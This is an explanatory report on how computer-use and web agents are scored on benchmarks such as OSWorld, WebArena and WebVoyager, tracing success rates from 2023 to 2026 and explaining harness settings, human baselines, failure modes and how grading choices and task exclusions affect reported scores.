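# Computer-Use Success Rates Since 2023: How AI Agents Reached Reported Human Scores and What Drove the Rise

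## What a computer-use success rate measures

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating software through its interface, usually by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Researchers measure these agents with test suites, which are fixed collections of tasks. Each task has a checker, usually a program but sometimes another model, that checks after the run whether the agent completed the task. The success rate is the share of a suite's tasks that the checker marks as completed.

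OSWorld is the main benchmark for desktop work. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a success rate of 12.24% for the best agent of the time and 72.36% for their human testers. By August 2026, the best reported rate for a single model was 86%. The meaning of these rates depends on how a run works, what the tasks involve and how the human testers got their score.

### One task from start to verdict

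In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives this example of an instruction: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

Before the agent does anything, the harness prepares a computer. The harness is the code and settings used to run a suite, including screen resolution, tools, token limits and waiting times. It reads the task's configuration file, starts a virtual machine (a complete simulated computer inside a real one) and restores a saved snapshot, so that each run begins from the same state. It then copies in the files the task needs and opens them. For this task, it opens a presentation in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint. Xie and colleagues chose starting points like this because people often want help in the middle of their work.

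The agent then receives the instruction and an observation of the screen, normally a screenshot, which is 1920 by 1080 pixels by default. Some agents receive an accessibility tree as well as the screenshot or in place of it. This is a text description of the elements on screen, with their names, positions and sizes. In the original experiments, the model was prompted to write a short reflection on the screen and its earlier actions, followed by Python code to control the mouse and keyboard. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks at that pixel. The harness runs the code, waits for the software to respond, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, and the cycle repeats.

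According to LibreOffice's *Getting Started Guide 26.2*, right-clicking a slide in Impress's Slides pane opens a menu with a command to duplicate the slide. An agent could select the last two thumbnails in the pane, right-click and choose that command. To do this, it has to know that the menu exists and click the right spots. Grounding is the step of turning an intention such as "right-click the last thumbnail" into the right screen position or interface element. An agent with poor grounding can have a good plan and still click on a text box in the middle of the slide, and it then has to notice the mistake in the next screenshot.

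The run ends when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to declare the task impossible, or uses up its step budget, which is the maximum number of actions or turns the harness allows on one task. Xie and colleagues set the budget at 15 steps, with a time limit of 30 minutes.

After the agent finishes, the harness in many OSWorld tasks brings the document's window to the front and presses Ctrl+S, so an agent that didn't save its work can still pass. According to OSWorld's documentation, a "getter" function then fetches the evidence, such as the finished presentation, and a "metric" function judges it. For office documents, the metric usually compares the agent's file with a gold file, a reference copy that contains the correct result. Other checkers read browser cookies, application settings or the text of an unsent email.

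The checker tests only the final state, so an agent that made the two copies with a Python script, without opening a menu, would also pass. Its accuracy depends on how well its author foresaw the acceptable answers. The slide instruction doesn't specify whether the two copies should go together at the end or each directly after its original. A checker with one gold file would accept only one of those orders, although the task format lets an author list several alternatives and accept any of them. The maintainers had to repair many checkers in July 2025, partly because of problems like this.

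### From verdicts to a percentage

Each run earns a score between 0 and 1, and the success rate is the average:

success rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

where r is the score on one task and N is the number of tasks attempted. Nearly all scores are 0 or 1, but some checkers award a fraction for a partly correct result. The effect on the total is usually small. The 12.24% of 2024, for instance, works out at about 45.2 tasks out of 369. When N is 361, one task is worth 0.28 percentage points, so a two-point lead between agents amounts to about seven tasks.

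All-or-nothing scoring hides how much of a task a failed run completed. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a later suite of 305 longer tasks, people judged agents' progress on each subgoal. Agents completed 65.3% of subgoals, made some progress on another 8.4% and never attempted 23.1%. A run that finishes two of three subgoals earns nothing if the checker requires all three. Some newer suites therefore publish both a strict score (the share of tasks finished in full) and a partial score (the average share of checkpoints or credit earned per task). The two scores can differ widely for the same runs.

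A success rate also doesn't measure how many steps an agent takes. An agent that completes a task in 100 steps scores the same as one that completes it in 30, though it is much less pleasant to use. For this reason, *Odysseys* (2026), a suite of long web tasks, also reports the score earned per step, but it is an exception.

### What the tasks are

OSWorld contains 369 tasks. Nine computer science students who co-wrote the paper spent about 1,800 hours building them. They drew on forums, tutorials, how-to videos and similar sources, and took 84 tasks from earlier test suites. They invented many of the tasks that involve several applications because existing examples were scarce. The table, based on Xie and colleagues, shows the types of task in the suite and the human success rate for each.

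| Group | Applications | Tasks | Deliberately impossible | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Ubuntu settings, files, terminal | 24 | 5 | 75.00% |
| Office | LibreOffice Calc (47), Impress (47), Writer (23) | 117 | 2 | 71.79% |
| Daily | Chrome (46), VLC (17), Thunderbird (15) | 78 | 7 | 70.51% |
| Professional | GIMP (26), VS Code (23) | 49 | 15 | 73.47% |
| Workflow | Several applications together | 101 | 1 | 73.27% |
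| All | | 369 | 30 | 72.36% |

Many published OSWorld scores cover only 361 of the benchmark's 369 tasks. The other eight need a working Google Drive account, and Google's security checks often block automated logins. The *OSWorld* page, run by the benchmark's maintainers at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, accepts results on either set.

OSWorld's main suite runs entirely on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and most of its applications are open source. It excludes Windows and macOS mainly because of licensing. Office workers more often use Microsoft Office on Windows, so the exact menus they see differ from those in the suite. Epoch AI suspects that this difference matters little and that, if anything, OSWorld scores may understate agents' ability on more popular software.

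Most of the tasks are short. For Abhyankar and colleagues' *OSWorld-Human* (2025), two computer science graduate students worked out the fewest human actions needed to complete each task. According to Epoch AI's summary, the median is six actions, and most tasks take fewer than ten. About 12% take more than 20, and 5% take more than 50. A typical six-action task is to produce a green background layer in an image that is already open in GIMP, an image editor. A much longer task, at 104 actions, is to mark students' multiple-choice exams and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet.

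About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design. They ask for a feature that the application has dropped or never had, often because a real user on a forum believed it existed. One asks the agent to change Chrome's interface language to Korean, which the suite counts as infeasible on its Ubuntu machine. An agent passes these tasks only by declaring them impossible, so one that immediately declared every task impossible would score about 8%.

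### What a bare percentage leaves out

Two agents can both have "an OSWorld score" and have taken noticeably different tests.

OSWorld scores come from different versions of the suite, so the version is the first thing to check. The original dates from April 2024. In July 2025 the maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, which kept the task set but changed many checkers and some instructions. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since then. Many people still call all of these versions "OSWorld". A separate successor, OSWorld 2.0, followed in June 2026.

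Success rates depend heavily on how many steps an agent is allowed. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports results for OpenAI's o3 model ranging from 9.1% to 23.0%, depending on the step limit. The number of actions in a step also varies between models. In *Odysseys*, where one step is one call to the model, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per call and sometimes sent as many as 24, while Claude Opus 4.6 always sent one. At those rates, a 100-step limit allows GPT-5.4 about twice as many actions as Claude Opus 4.6.

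Agents also differ in their inputs and tools. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, scored 5.26% with screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the accessibility tree. Some agents are allowed to run code directly, which can change what the test measures, because by Epoch AI's count almost half of the tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that plans, remembers, calls tools or combines several models. In one common arrangement, a general model decides what to do next and a second, specialised model finds the place to click. The resulting score should be credited to the whole system rather than to either model alone.

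Routine settings also affect scores. The sample command in OSWorld's documentation waits three seconds after every action, and according to the same page, missing account or proxy settings make some tasks fail whatever the agent does. Steel, which keeps a public table of agents' scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% on a revised harness, replacing an earlier 79.6%, a difference of about 21 tasks for a model of the same name. Other settings may have changed too, so the increase can't be attributed to the harness alone, but a model's published score can change by this much after release.

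That entry is also a good example of a properly labelled score: 361 tasks, at most 100 steps, one attempt per task, averaged over five runs of the suite. Models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Averaging reduces this variation in the score without raising the expected result. In best-of-N, by contrast, the agent runs each task N times and submits the attempt that a selector judges best, which can raise the score well above that of a single attempt.

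Interpreting a success rate also requires knowing who ran the test. Developers may run OSWorld on their own machines and publish the results. XLANG Lab complained in 2025 that people were running their own modified copies, some with altered tasks, and that scores were becoming hard to compare. It now keeps a separate list of verified results, for which it normally runs the agent itself. There are also independent versions of the test, such as the UK AI Security Institute's *OSWorld* implementation, which can run a small subset of the tasks or only chosen applications. Such a run is useful for a quick check, but its percentage is not comparable with one from the full suite.

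### Where the human figure comes from

The 72.36% human success rate comes from the original paper. The testers were university computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the applications before. Xie and colleagues recorded how long each task took and whether the result was correct. The median time was 111.94 seconds, but a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI expects that many of these tasks took so long because people were learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. On 100 tasks from WebArena, a suite of website tasks, people tested with the same procedure succeeded 88% of the time, with a median time of 35 seconds.

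The students' score corresponds to 267 successes on 369 tasks. The figures for the five groups also convert to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that each task was scored once. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar work, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 4.6 points, so an agent's score of 74% is higher than the students' reported score but too close to it to show that the agent is better at such work.

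The original study's human score of about 72% is an average for newcomers, not a ceiling. Epoch AI assumes that a mix of ambiguous instructions, limited motivation and invalid tasks caused the students' errors. The maintainers have since fixed some of the invalid tasks, but in their 2025 post they still compared agents on the repaired suite with the original human score. People might well do better on the repaired version, because some of the old checkers rejected correct work.

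People can score higher than the reported human baseline, though how much higher is only partly known. For *OSWorld-Human*, graduate students carried out their own action lists by hand in the virtual machine and passed all 369 tasks. This was hardly a fair test, because they had the sources and many of the gold files to work from. Still, it shows that someone who knows the software and what the checker requires can pass every task, 102 more than the students who set the baseline.

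## 2023 to 2024: the first realistic test suites and why agents failed them

Until 2023, researchers mostly tested computer-use agents on toy web pages. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) introduced one widely used collection, MiniWoB++. Agents can operate these pages, and a program scores each attempt. But the pages measure only 160 by 210 pixels, according to *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025), and the tasks consist of basic clicking, typing, dragging and form-filling. The examples shown in *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) include a miniature flight-booking form.

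Mind2Web, from June 2023, made the opposite compromise, using real pages but only as recordings. It had over 2,000 tasks from 137 websites, according to *Synapse* (2023). A real page can contain thousands of elements, too many for the language models of the time to read. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a small model to discard most of them and a larger one to choose from the rest, as in a multiple-choice test. The agent predicted one action at each step of a recorded human demonstration, without operating the site, and the scorer compared each prediction with what the person had done.

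This method penalises agents for harmless differences. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that the scorer rejected equivalent elements nested deeper in the page. It also required an agent to type into a text box straight away, while ScribeAgent's model clicked on the box first. An agent that reached the goal by another route would fail at the first step that differed from the recording.

Four test suites released between July 2023 and September 2024 replaced the recordings with running software for the agent to work in. Each suite checks the result, so the agent can reach the goal by any route.

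### Self-hosted websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built four working websites for *WebArena*: a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of the programming site GitLab with 300 code repositories, and the administration pages of an online store. They added a map, a calculator, a notepad and an offline Wikipedia. Live websites change and try to block bots, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly. The team therefore packaged its sites so that anyone can run them and reset them to the same starting state.

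The team made the suite's 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates. In one of the longer tasks, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map, and write the route into a file on GitLab. For questions, the checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, sometimes using GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading language model) to judge whether the two mean the same thing. For other tasks, a program inspects the website itself. For example, if the agent has to ask on the New York forum whether one needs a car there, the program checks the newest post's forum and wording.

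The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed only 14.41% of the tasks (117), even though it didn't have to find buttons in a screenshot. It worked from the accessibility tree, in which every element had a number, so it could press "Add to Cart" by writing `click [1582]`.

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) has 910 tasks that require an agent to look at pictures, which WebArena's tasks don't. It uses WebArena's shop and forum, plus a new site of classified advertisements with 65,955 listings. A quarter of the tasks come with an image. For example, the agent may receive a photograph of a man and have to add something like his shirt to a wish list. Many products would be acceptable, so the checker uses a second model to judge whether the chosen product's picture shows a polo shirt and whether the shirt is green.

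GPT-4 completed 7.25% of these tasks from the page's text alone. Adding machine-written captions for the images raised this to 12.75%. GPT-4V, which could also see a screenshot, reached 15.05%, and drawing numbered boxes around the elements in the screenshot raised that to 16.37%, the best result at launch. Captions accounted for more than half of the total improvement over plain text. Koh and colleagues later ran GPT-4o, OpenAI's next model, with the numbered boxes and got 19.78%. Scores on web suites later rose much higher, and Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) have since used the WebArena name for a new benchmark, *WebArena-Pro*.

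### Whole desktops

OSWorld extended the approach from the browser to the whole computer in April 2024. Xie and colleagues objected that earlier suites restricted what an agent could do, such as WebArena, where it couldn't right-click or hold down Ctrl to select several items. OSWorld gave agents the full mouse and keyboard and any application on the machine. This variety made results much harder to check, so the suite needed 134 different evaluation functions, compared with five in WebArena by Xie and colleagues' count. The best agent was GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree without any image of the screen, with a success rate of 12.24%.

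In September 2024, a Microsoft-led team brought OSWorld's design to Windows 11 with *Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The team adapted about two thirds of its 154 tasks from OSWorld and wrote the rest for Windows programs such as File Explorer, Settings and Paint. The office tasks still use LibreOffice. Running hundreds of tasks one after another can take days, so the team spread them over many cloud machines and cut a full run to as little as 20 minutes. *ANCHOR* (2026) still reported results using Windows Agent Arena's official checkers.

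Bonatti and colleagues' agent, Navi, completed 19.5% of the tasks with GPT-4V. That is higher than the 12.24% reported in OSWorld five months earlier, but it is weak evidence of progress because a third of the tasks were new, the model was of the same generation, and Navi received more help, including a list of open windows, the clipboard's contents and the output of a separate model that detects text and icons on the screen.

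| Suite | Release | Tasks | Best agent at launch | Success rate | Human figure | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | 812 | GPT-4, text | 14.41% | 78.24% | Five graduate students, on 170 tasks |
| VisualWebArena | January 2024 | 910 | GPT-4V, screenshot with numbered boxes | 16.37% | 88.70% | Seven college students, on 230 tasks |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 369 | GPT-4, text | 12.24% | 72.36% | Computer science students, on all tasks |
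| Windows Agent Arena | September 2024 | 154 | Navi with GPT-4V, screenshot with numbered boxes | 19.5% | 74.5% | One casual Windows user |

The human figures are less precise than they look. Zhou and colleagues' students completed 78% of a sample of WebArena tasks, while Xie and colleagues' testers completed 88% of another sample. The Windows figure comes from one person, who worked for about an hour and a half over five sittings, without help or internet searches. This person completed 91.7% of the tasks in small utilities such as Clock and Paint but only 42.8% of those in the VLC video player.

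Many human failures were careless. In WebArena, half came from misreading the question, such as giving a distance instead of a travel time, or from leaving the answer or the work incomplete. In VisualWebArena, some people searched for a post for five to ten minutes, assumed it didn't exist and gave up. Koh and colleagues suggested that strong agents could eventually beat people on such tasks. These human errors mattered little in 2024, when agents trailed people by 55 to 72 points.

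### Screenshots, text and numbered marks

Xie and colleagues tested OSWorld agents with four kinds of input. The first was a screenshot alone, so the model had to work out the pixel position of everything it clicked. The second was the accessibility tree, and the third combined the two. The fourth, called Set-of-Mark, used the tree to draw a numbered box around each element on the screenshot, so the model could give a number instead of a position. The table shows the overall success rates of the main models.

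| Model | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Both | Numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (tree) and GPT-4V (other inputs) | 5.26% | 12.24% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.36% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini Pro (tree) and Gemini Pro Vision (other inputs) | 5.80% | 2.37% | 3.48% | 1.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.40% | 4.81% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42% | not tested | 4.41% | 6.72% |

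No agent that saw only screenshots reached 6%, though an agent that declared every task impossible would have scored about 8%. Even the highest screenshot-only score may overstate the agent's ability. Xie and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini Pro, when it had only screenshots, readily declared tasks impossible and so passed some of the impossible ones by luck.

For OpenAI's models, the accessibility tree more than doubled the success rate. The tree lists the positions and sizes of on-screen elements, so an agent can calculate where to click. In one run in the image editor GIMP, the agent took the listed position of the Colors menu, added half the menu's width and half its height, and clicked on the exact centre. From a screenshot, it would have had to estimate that point. According to Xie and colleagues, most models of the time had learned from images with far lower resolution than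 a modern screen. When the researchers shrank the screenshots on a tenth of the tasks, the success rate fell. A longer history of earlier steps helped agents when it included text from the tree, but not when it contained only screenshots.

The extra input did not help every model. Gemini Pro Vision did worse with the tree than without it, and numbered marks helped Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus but cut GPT-4o's score by more than half compared with the plain tree. Xie and colleagues suspected that the marks cluttered the screen, since a spreadsheet has hundreds of cells and each can get its own box. Some actions also need a precise point that no box marks. On web pages, which usually have fewer elements, the same technique had given GPT-4V its best score.

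Windows Agent Arena showed a similar pattern. Its agent, Navi, always used numbered marks, but Bonatti and colleagues varied how it found the elements to mark. With GPT-4V and their best screen-reading model, adding Windows' own list of elements raised the success rate from 12.5% to 19.5%. When they made the same change with GPT-4o, the rate fell from 9.4% to 8.6%, a difference of about one task.

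The text also has drawbacks. A raw accessibility tree in OSWorld usually runs to more than a million tokens, the word fragments that models read. Even after heavy filtering, an agent needed room for about 6,000 tokens to fit nine out of ten screens. On Windows, fetching the tree for a complex screen could take several minutes, and some software doesn't provide a usable one. Xie and colleagues therefore argued that the long-term goal should be agents that use only screenshots, even though screenshots alone gave the worst results at the time.

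### How the runs failed

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed OSWorld runs from different settings and found misplaced clicks in more than 75% of them. The comments in the agent's code often described a sensible plan, but the click missed its target. On Nike's website, one agent aimed for a product category, clicked the favourites button instead and couldn't navigate back. A misplaced click could also open a pop-up or an unrelated program, and many agents then kept clicking the same wrong spot until they used up their 15 steps.

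More accurate clicking alone would probably have left most of the gap between agents and humans in place. The 75% figure shows how common misplaced clicks were, but a run can contain several faults, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agents would have completed if every click had been accurate. When GPT-4 worked from the tree, it had the listed position of each element and still failed almost 88% of the tasks. The two web suites also let agents choose elements by number, and their best agents failed more than 80% of the time.

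The second reason given for the failures was that agents knew too little about applications. Claude 3 Opus double-clicked a file to select it, which opens the file instead, and mistook one spreadsheet column for the next. GPT-4V tried to use web pages without first closing the cookie notices that covered them. Xie and colleagues attributed such errors to a lack of training data, because the internet has few step-by-step records of people using software.

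It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent failed because it lacked knowledge or because it clicked in the wrong place. In the GIMP run mentioned above, the agent was trying to reduce an image's brightness. Xie and colleagues cite the run as an example of an agent not knowing which menu to use, but the agent's code names a "Brightness-Contrast" entry in the Colors menu. The agent guessed how many pixels down the menu this entry was, opened the settings for shadows, exposure, colour balance and colour temperature by mistake, and cancelled each one. It seems to have known which entry it needed but misjudged its position.

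Agents also coped badly with small changes to the screen. Xie and colleagues picked 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did fairly well, succeeding about 51% of the time. They then moved the application's window, shrank it, or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. The success rate fell by more than 60%, and by as much as 80% in some cases. People can drag a window back or maximise it, but the agents often failed to do so.

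Agents did best where they could avoid the graphical interface. GPT-4o, given both a screenshot and the accessibility tree, completed 10 of OSWorld's 24 operating-system tasks but only about 6% of the office tasks. Typed commands can solve many of the operating-system tasks. One agent trimmed a video with a command-line program even though it was told to use GIMP.

Agents often repeated actions on the web too, even though aiming wasn't an issue there. In WebArena, GPT-4 repeatedly typed "DMV area" into a search box that already contained those words until it reached the step limit. A VisualWebArena agent was asked to add South Korea's country code to the front of a phone number. It added the full number after the old one instead of replacing it, saw that the result was wrong, and tried the same correction until it ran out of steps. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training on conversations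 was partly to blame. A chatbot mostly responds to what is in front of it and can ignore small differences in wording, whereas an agent has to explore and notice when a box is already full.

Some agents failed by stopping too soon. Zhou and colleagues told agents in the prompt to answer "N/A" if they believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing this instruction raised GPT-4's success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%, which became WebArena's launch result. The published percentages imply that the suite has 36 impossible tasks. Without the instruction, GPT-4 completed 101 of the other 776 tasks instead of 67, but recognised only 16 of the impossible ones instead of 28. The same change lowered the older GPT-3.5's success rate from 8.75% to 6.16%.

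VisualWebArena agents gave up early even without such obvious prompting. One found the right chocolate bars and planned the order correctly, but stopped because the "add to cart" button was just below the visible part of the page. Others undid their own work. One agent was asked to add a poster with waves to a wish list, and did so, but removed it after seeing that the list's text didn't mention waves.

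Agents that completed one task also often failed very similar ones. GPT-4 completed every version of only four of the 61 WebArena task templates on which the GPT models had any success. For example, copying one named code repository to the user's own account was easy, but copying all of Facebook's repositories meant repeating the same steps many times. Longer tasks were also harder in OSWorld. GPT-4V with numbered marks passed 16.78% of the tasks that took people less than a minute, but only 4.59% of those that took them more than three. Human success also fell, from 84.91% to 49.57%.

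### What researchers expected to help

Xie and colleagues' first priority was grounding. They wanted models that could read high-resolution screens and click accurately, and thought this might require changes to the models' basic training and even their structure. From October 2024, developers released models trained specifically for this. Bonatti and colleagues saw the same need in the failures of their agent, Navi. In one run, it wrote that it would move to the colour red and then chose the number of the yellow box. Their best screen-reading model attached a short description to each icon, which they believed was the main reason it worked better than the others.

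The web researchers put more weight on planning and memory. Zhou and colleagues wanted agents that explore, recover from errors and reuse methods that worked on earlier tasks. Some evidence suggested that simple changes could help. GPT-3.5's WebArena score rose from 6.41% to 8.75% when it wrote out its reasoning before each action. Koh and colleagues thought that a better record of past steps would reduce the loops. They also expected gains from training on examples of web use, because Gemini Pro's success rate had risen from 2.86% with no worked examples in the prompt to 6.04% with three.

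Bonatti and colleagues also proposed splitting the work between a general agent and models specialised for particular jobs. They further suggested reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Recordings of people using computers were scarce, but the new suites could supply many practice tasks, and their checkers could provide the reward.

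## Web agents from 2024 to 2026: self-hosted sites and the live web

When WebArena launched in July 2023, the best agent completed about 14% of its tasks. By May 2026, the best score on the full suite was 75.7%, and the same agent had a higher success rate than people on the tasks that people had tried. Several developers reported scores above 90% on live websites, but these are harder to interpret because websites change between tests, developers leave out different tasks, and another AI model often grades the results.

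### WebArena: from 14% to the human figure

The table shows systems that mark the main stages of the rise. It draws on Steel's list of 52 WebArena entries and a comparison in *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026). Each score after the first comes from the system's own developers.

| Reported | System | Main addition | Score on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | Launch result | 14.4% |
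| October 2024 | AgentOccam-Judge (Amazon) | A second use of the model to choose between actions | 45.7% |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | A model trained to use a computer, with site-specific prompts | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | CUGA (IBM) | A more elaborate scaffold, with site-specific prompts | 61.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | A separate tool that finds described items in a screenshot | 68.0% |
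| January 2026 | OpAgent (CodeFuse AI) | Separate planning, reviewing and clicking roles, with site-specific prompts | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | Search over several possible courses of action | 73.2% |
| May 2026 | cotomi Act (NEC) | Written descriptions of what changed on the page | 75.7% |

The early gains owed a lot to scaffolds. AgentOccam-Judge scored three times as high as the launch model using GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of that model. SteP, another early system, reached 33.5% with site-specific prompts, which describe a site's interface and how to navigate it. With these prompts, an agent does not need to do the exploration that GPT-4 had failed at in 2023. But someone has to write them for each site, so a score obtained with them is a poor guide to how an agent would do on an unfamiliar site. According to Oyamada and colleagues, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent also used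 site-specific prompts.

Other developers had their agents learn from records of earlier tasks. ScribeAgent, which combined GPT-4o with a smaller model trained on private workflow records, reached 53.0% in December 2024. A month later, AgentSymbiotic reached 52.1% by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of similar past runs to consult.

OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. It scored 58.1% in January 2025, one percentage point above the 57.1% that the start-up Jace AI had reported in August 2024, so the jump was smaller than it looks in the table. Jace AI didn't disclose which models its system used. By February 2026, Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, scored 58.9% using the browser's graphical interface without external tools.

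After Operator, the best score rose by a few points at a time. OpAgent used Gemini 3 Pro to plan, review and summarise, and a separately trained model for grounding. WebTactix explored a tree of possible courses of action instead of committing to one. Its developers reported 74.3%, excluding 13 tasks that had no verdict. The table lists 73.2%, which counts those tasks as failures.

NEC's cotomi Act focuses on what the model reads. After each action, a program compares the page before and after and describes the difference in words, such as a new "Submit" button. On 82 tasks from a repaired version of WebArena, adding these descriptions raised the success rate of a fairly small model, Gemma 4 31B, from 40.6% to 53.3%. Replacing old copies of the page with these descriptions cut the text per step from about 24,000 tokens to 6,300 without lowering accuracy. The agent also has coarser actions,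 such as scrolling straight to a named element, which might otherwise take dozens of small scrolls.

Oyamada and colleagues then tested the full system on the tasks from WebArena's human study, which they count as 179 (the original paper gives 170). The agent completed 80.4% of them, against 78.2% for people, a lead of about four tasks. It scored 76.5%, slightly below people, without two compute-intensive additions: generating several candidate actions at each step and choosing among them, and splitting long tasks between parallel copies of the agent.

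This sample seems to be easier than the full set of 812 tasks. Oyamada and colleagues calculated three earlier systems' scores on the sample, and all three scored between 2.6 and 7.3 points higher than on the full set. Comparing an agent's full-set score with the human figure therefore somewhat understates the agent's performance relative to humans.

Grading, by contrast, favors cotomi Act in comparisons with its predecessors. WebArena's automatic checkers sometimes pass failed runs and fail successful ones, so three people checked every verdict on cotomi Act's runs. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) found that human review of GPT-5.5's failed runs on a 165-task selection raised its scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points. If OpAgent's 71.6% came straight from the automatic checkers, as is usual, better grading could account for cotomi Act's whole lead over it.

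Developers of general models now mostly report scores on the repaired version, WebArena-Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports 67.3% for that model and 65.4% for GPT-5.2. The agent received both screenshots and the page's underlying structure. In the newest result, from November 2026, the largest NorthCUA model completed 600 of the 812 tasks, or 73.9% (*NorthCUA Technical Report*, 2026). Its developer, Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, trained the existing open model Qwen3.5 on more than four million recorded steps of software use, then used reinforcement learning on desktop and web tasks. The model's score is about four points below the original human figure, though the students attempted only a sample of the tasks and were graded by the old checkers.

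### Visual tasks and a wider range of sites

Later results for VisualWebArena are sparser and show agents much further behind people. The best evidence comes from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs graded by people. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its figures. On the VisualWebArena sample, human graders accepted 35.9% of GPT-4o's runs, 28.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 21.7% of those by Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The students had reached 88.70%. VisualWebArena's own checkers accepted only 17.4% of GPT-4o's runs, about half the share that human graders accepted. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found wrongly rejected runs, though fewer, at 3 of the 23 failures examined. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their results don't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

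WebArena-Pro provides more current results for self-hosted sites. Its 300 tasks cover 20 web applications, and some require the agent to understand audio or video. In an early summary, Kerboua and colleagues reported a best result of 37.0%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the November 2026 version, they report 62.3% for two programming agents, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. The best models reached 30.3% with a more conventional web scaffold. Kerboua and colleagues ran these tests themselves and allowed 50 steps per task.

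### WebVoyager: high scores on changing terms

Self-hosted suites contain only the few sites that researchers have copied. WebVoyager, a suite from early 2024, tests agents on the live web instead. It has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, GitHub, Google Flights and Booking.com. Some tasks were adapted from Mind2Web, and a language model wrote more in the same style. In one task, the agent must find a vegetarian lasagna recipe with zucchini and a rating of at least four stars.

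A fixed reference answer would soon go out of date on live sites, so WebVoyager uses a model to judge whether the agent completed the task, based on its screenshots and final answer. The model can grade hundreds of runs cheaply, but it can also accept a final answer that the screenshots don't support.

The original agent, built on GPT-4, completed 59.1% of the tasks with screenshots and 44.3% with text alone, according to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026). Within about a year, developers were reporting scores close to 90%. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) collected these results and what the developers had disclosed about their methods.

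| Agent | Reported score | Tasks left out | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E (Emergence AI) | 73.2% | None | One person per task |
| Proxy (Convergence) | 82% | 3 | A model, then people checked everything |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.8% | 8 | A model |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 87% | Number not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Browser Use | 89% | 55 | A model, then people rechecked failures |
| Project Mariner with tree search (Google DeepMind) | 90.5% | Number not disclosed | Three people per task |

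These agents' scores come from different versions of the test. Browser Use left out 55 tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues judged many of them merely difficult. Browser Use's reviewers also corrected results for runs that the judge had marked as failures or left undecided, but didn't check the successes for mistakes, so the corrections could only raise the score. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier. For example, they changed a request for a cookie recipe with a five-star rating to one for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars, which saves the agent from searching through many pages of results.

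Some changes were unavoidable because more than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, and an agent can no longer book a hotel for January 2024. Moving the dates forward keeps such tasks possible but can change their difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. The agent's location also matters, since sites show different pages in different countries.

Leaving tasks out can have a large effect on an agent's score. In *Back to Basics* (2026), one agent scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks in the suite and 69.2% on the 536 that remained after the researchers removed outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from their network. But the judge had marked 17 runs on the removed tasks as successful, so either some of those tasks were still possible or the judge was wrong.

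### "An Illusion of Progress?"

In April 2025 Xue and colleagues, at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether agents were as capable as these scores suggested. They first built a deliberately simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer on that page, without using the website any further. Human graders found that it completed 51% of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

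This worked because many of the tasks only require finding a fact, and a search engine often leads straight to the right page. A language model may even be able to answer without browsing. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the tasks, such as finding the world record for the men's 100 metres, make little use of a web agent's abilities.

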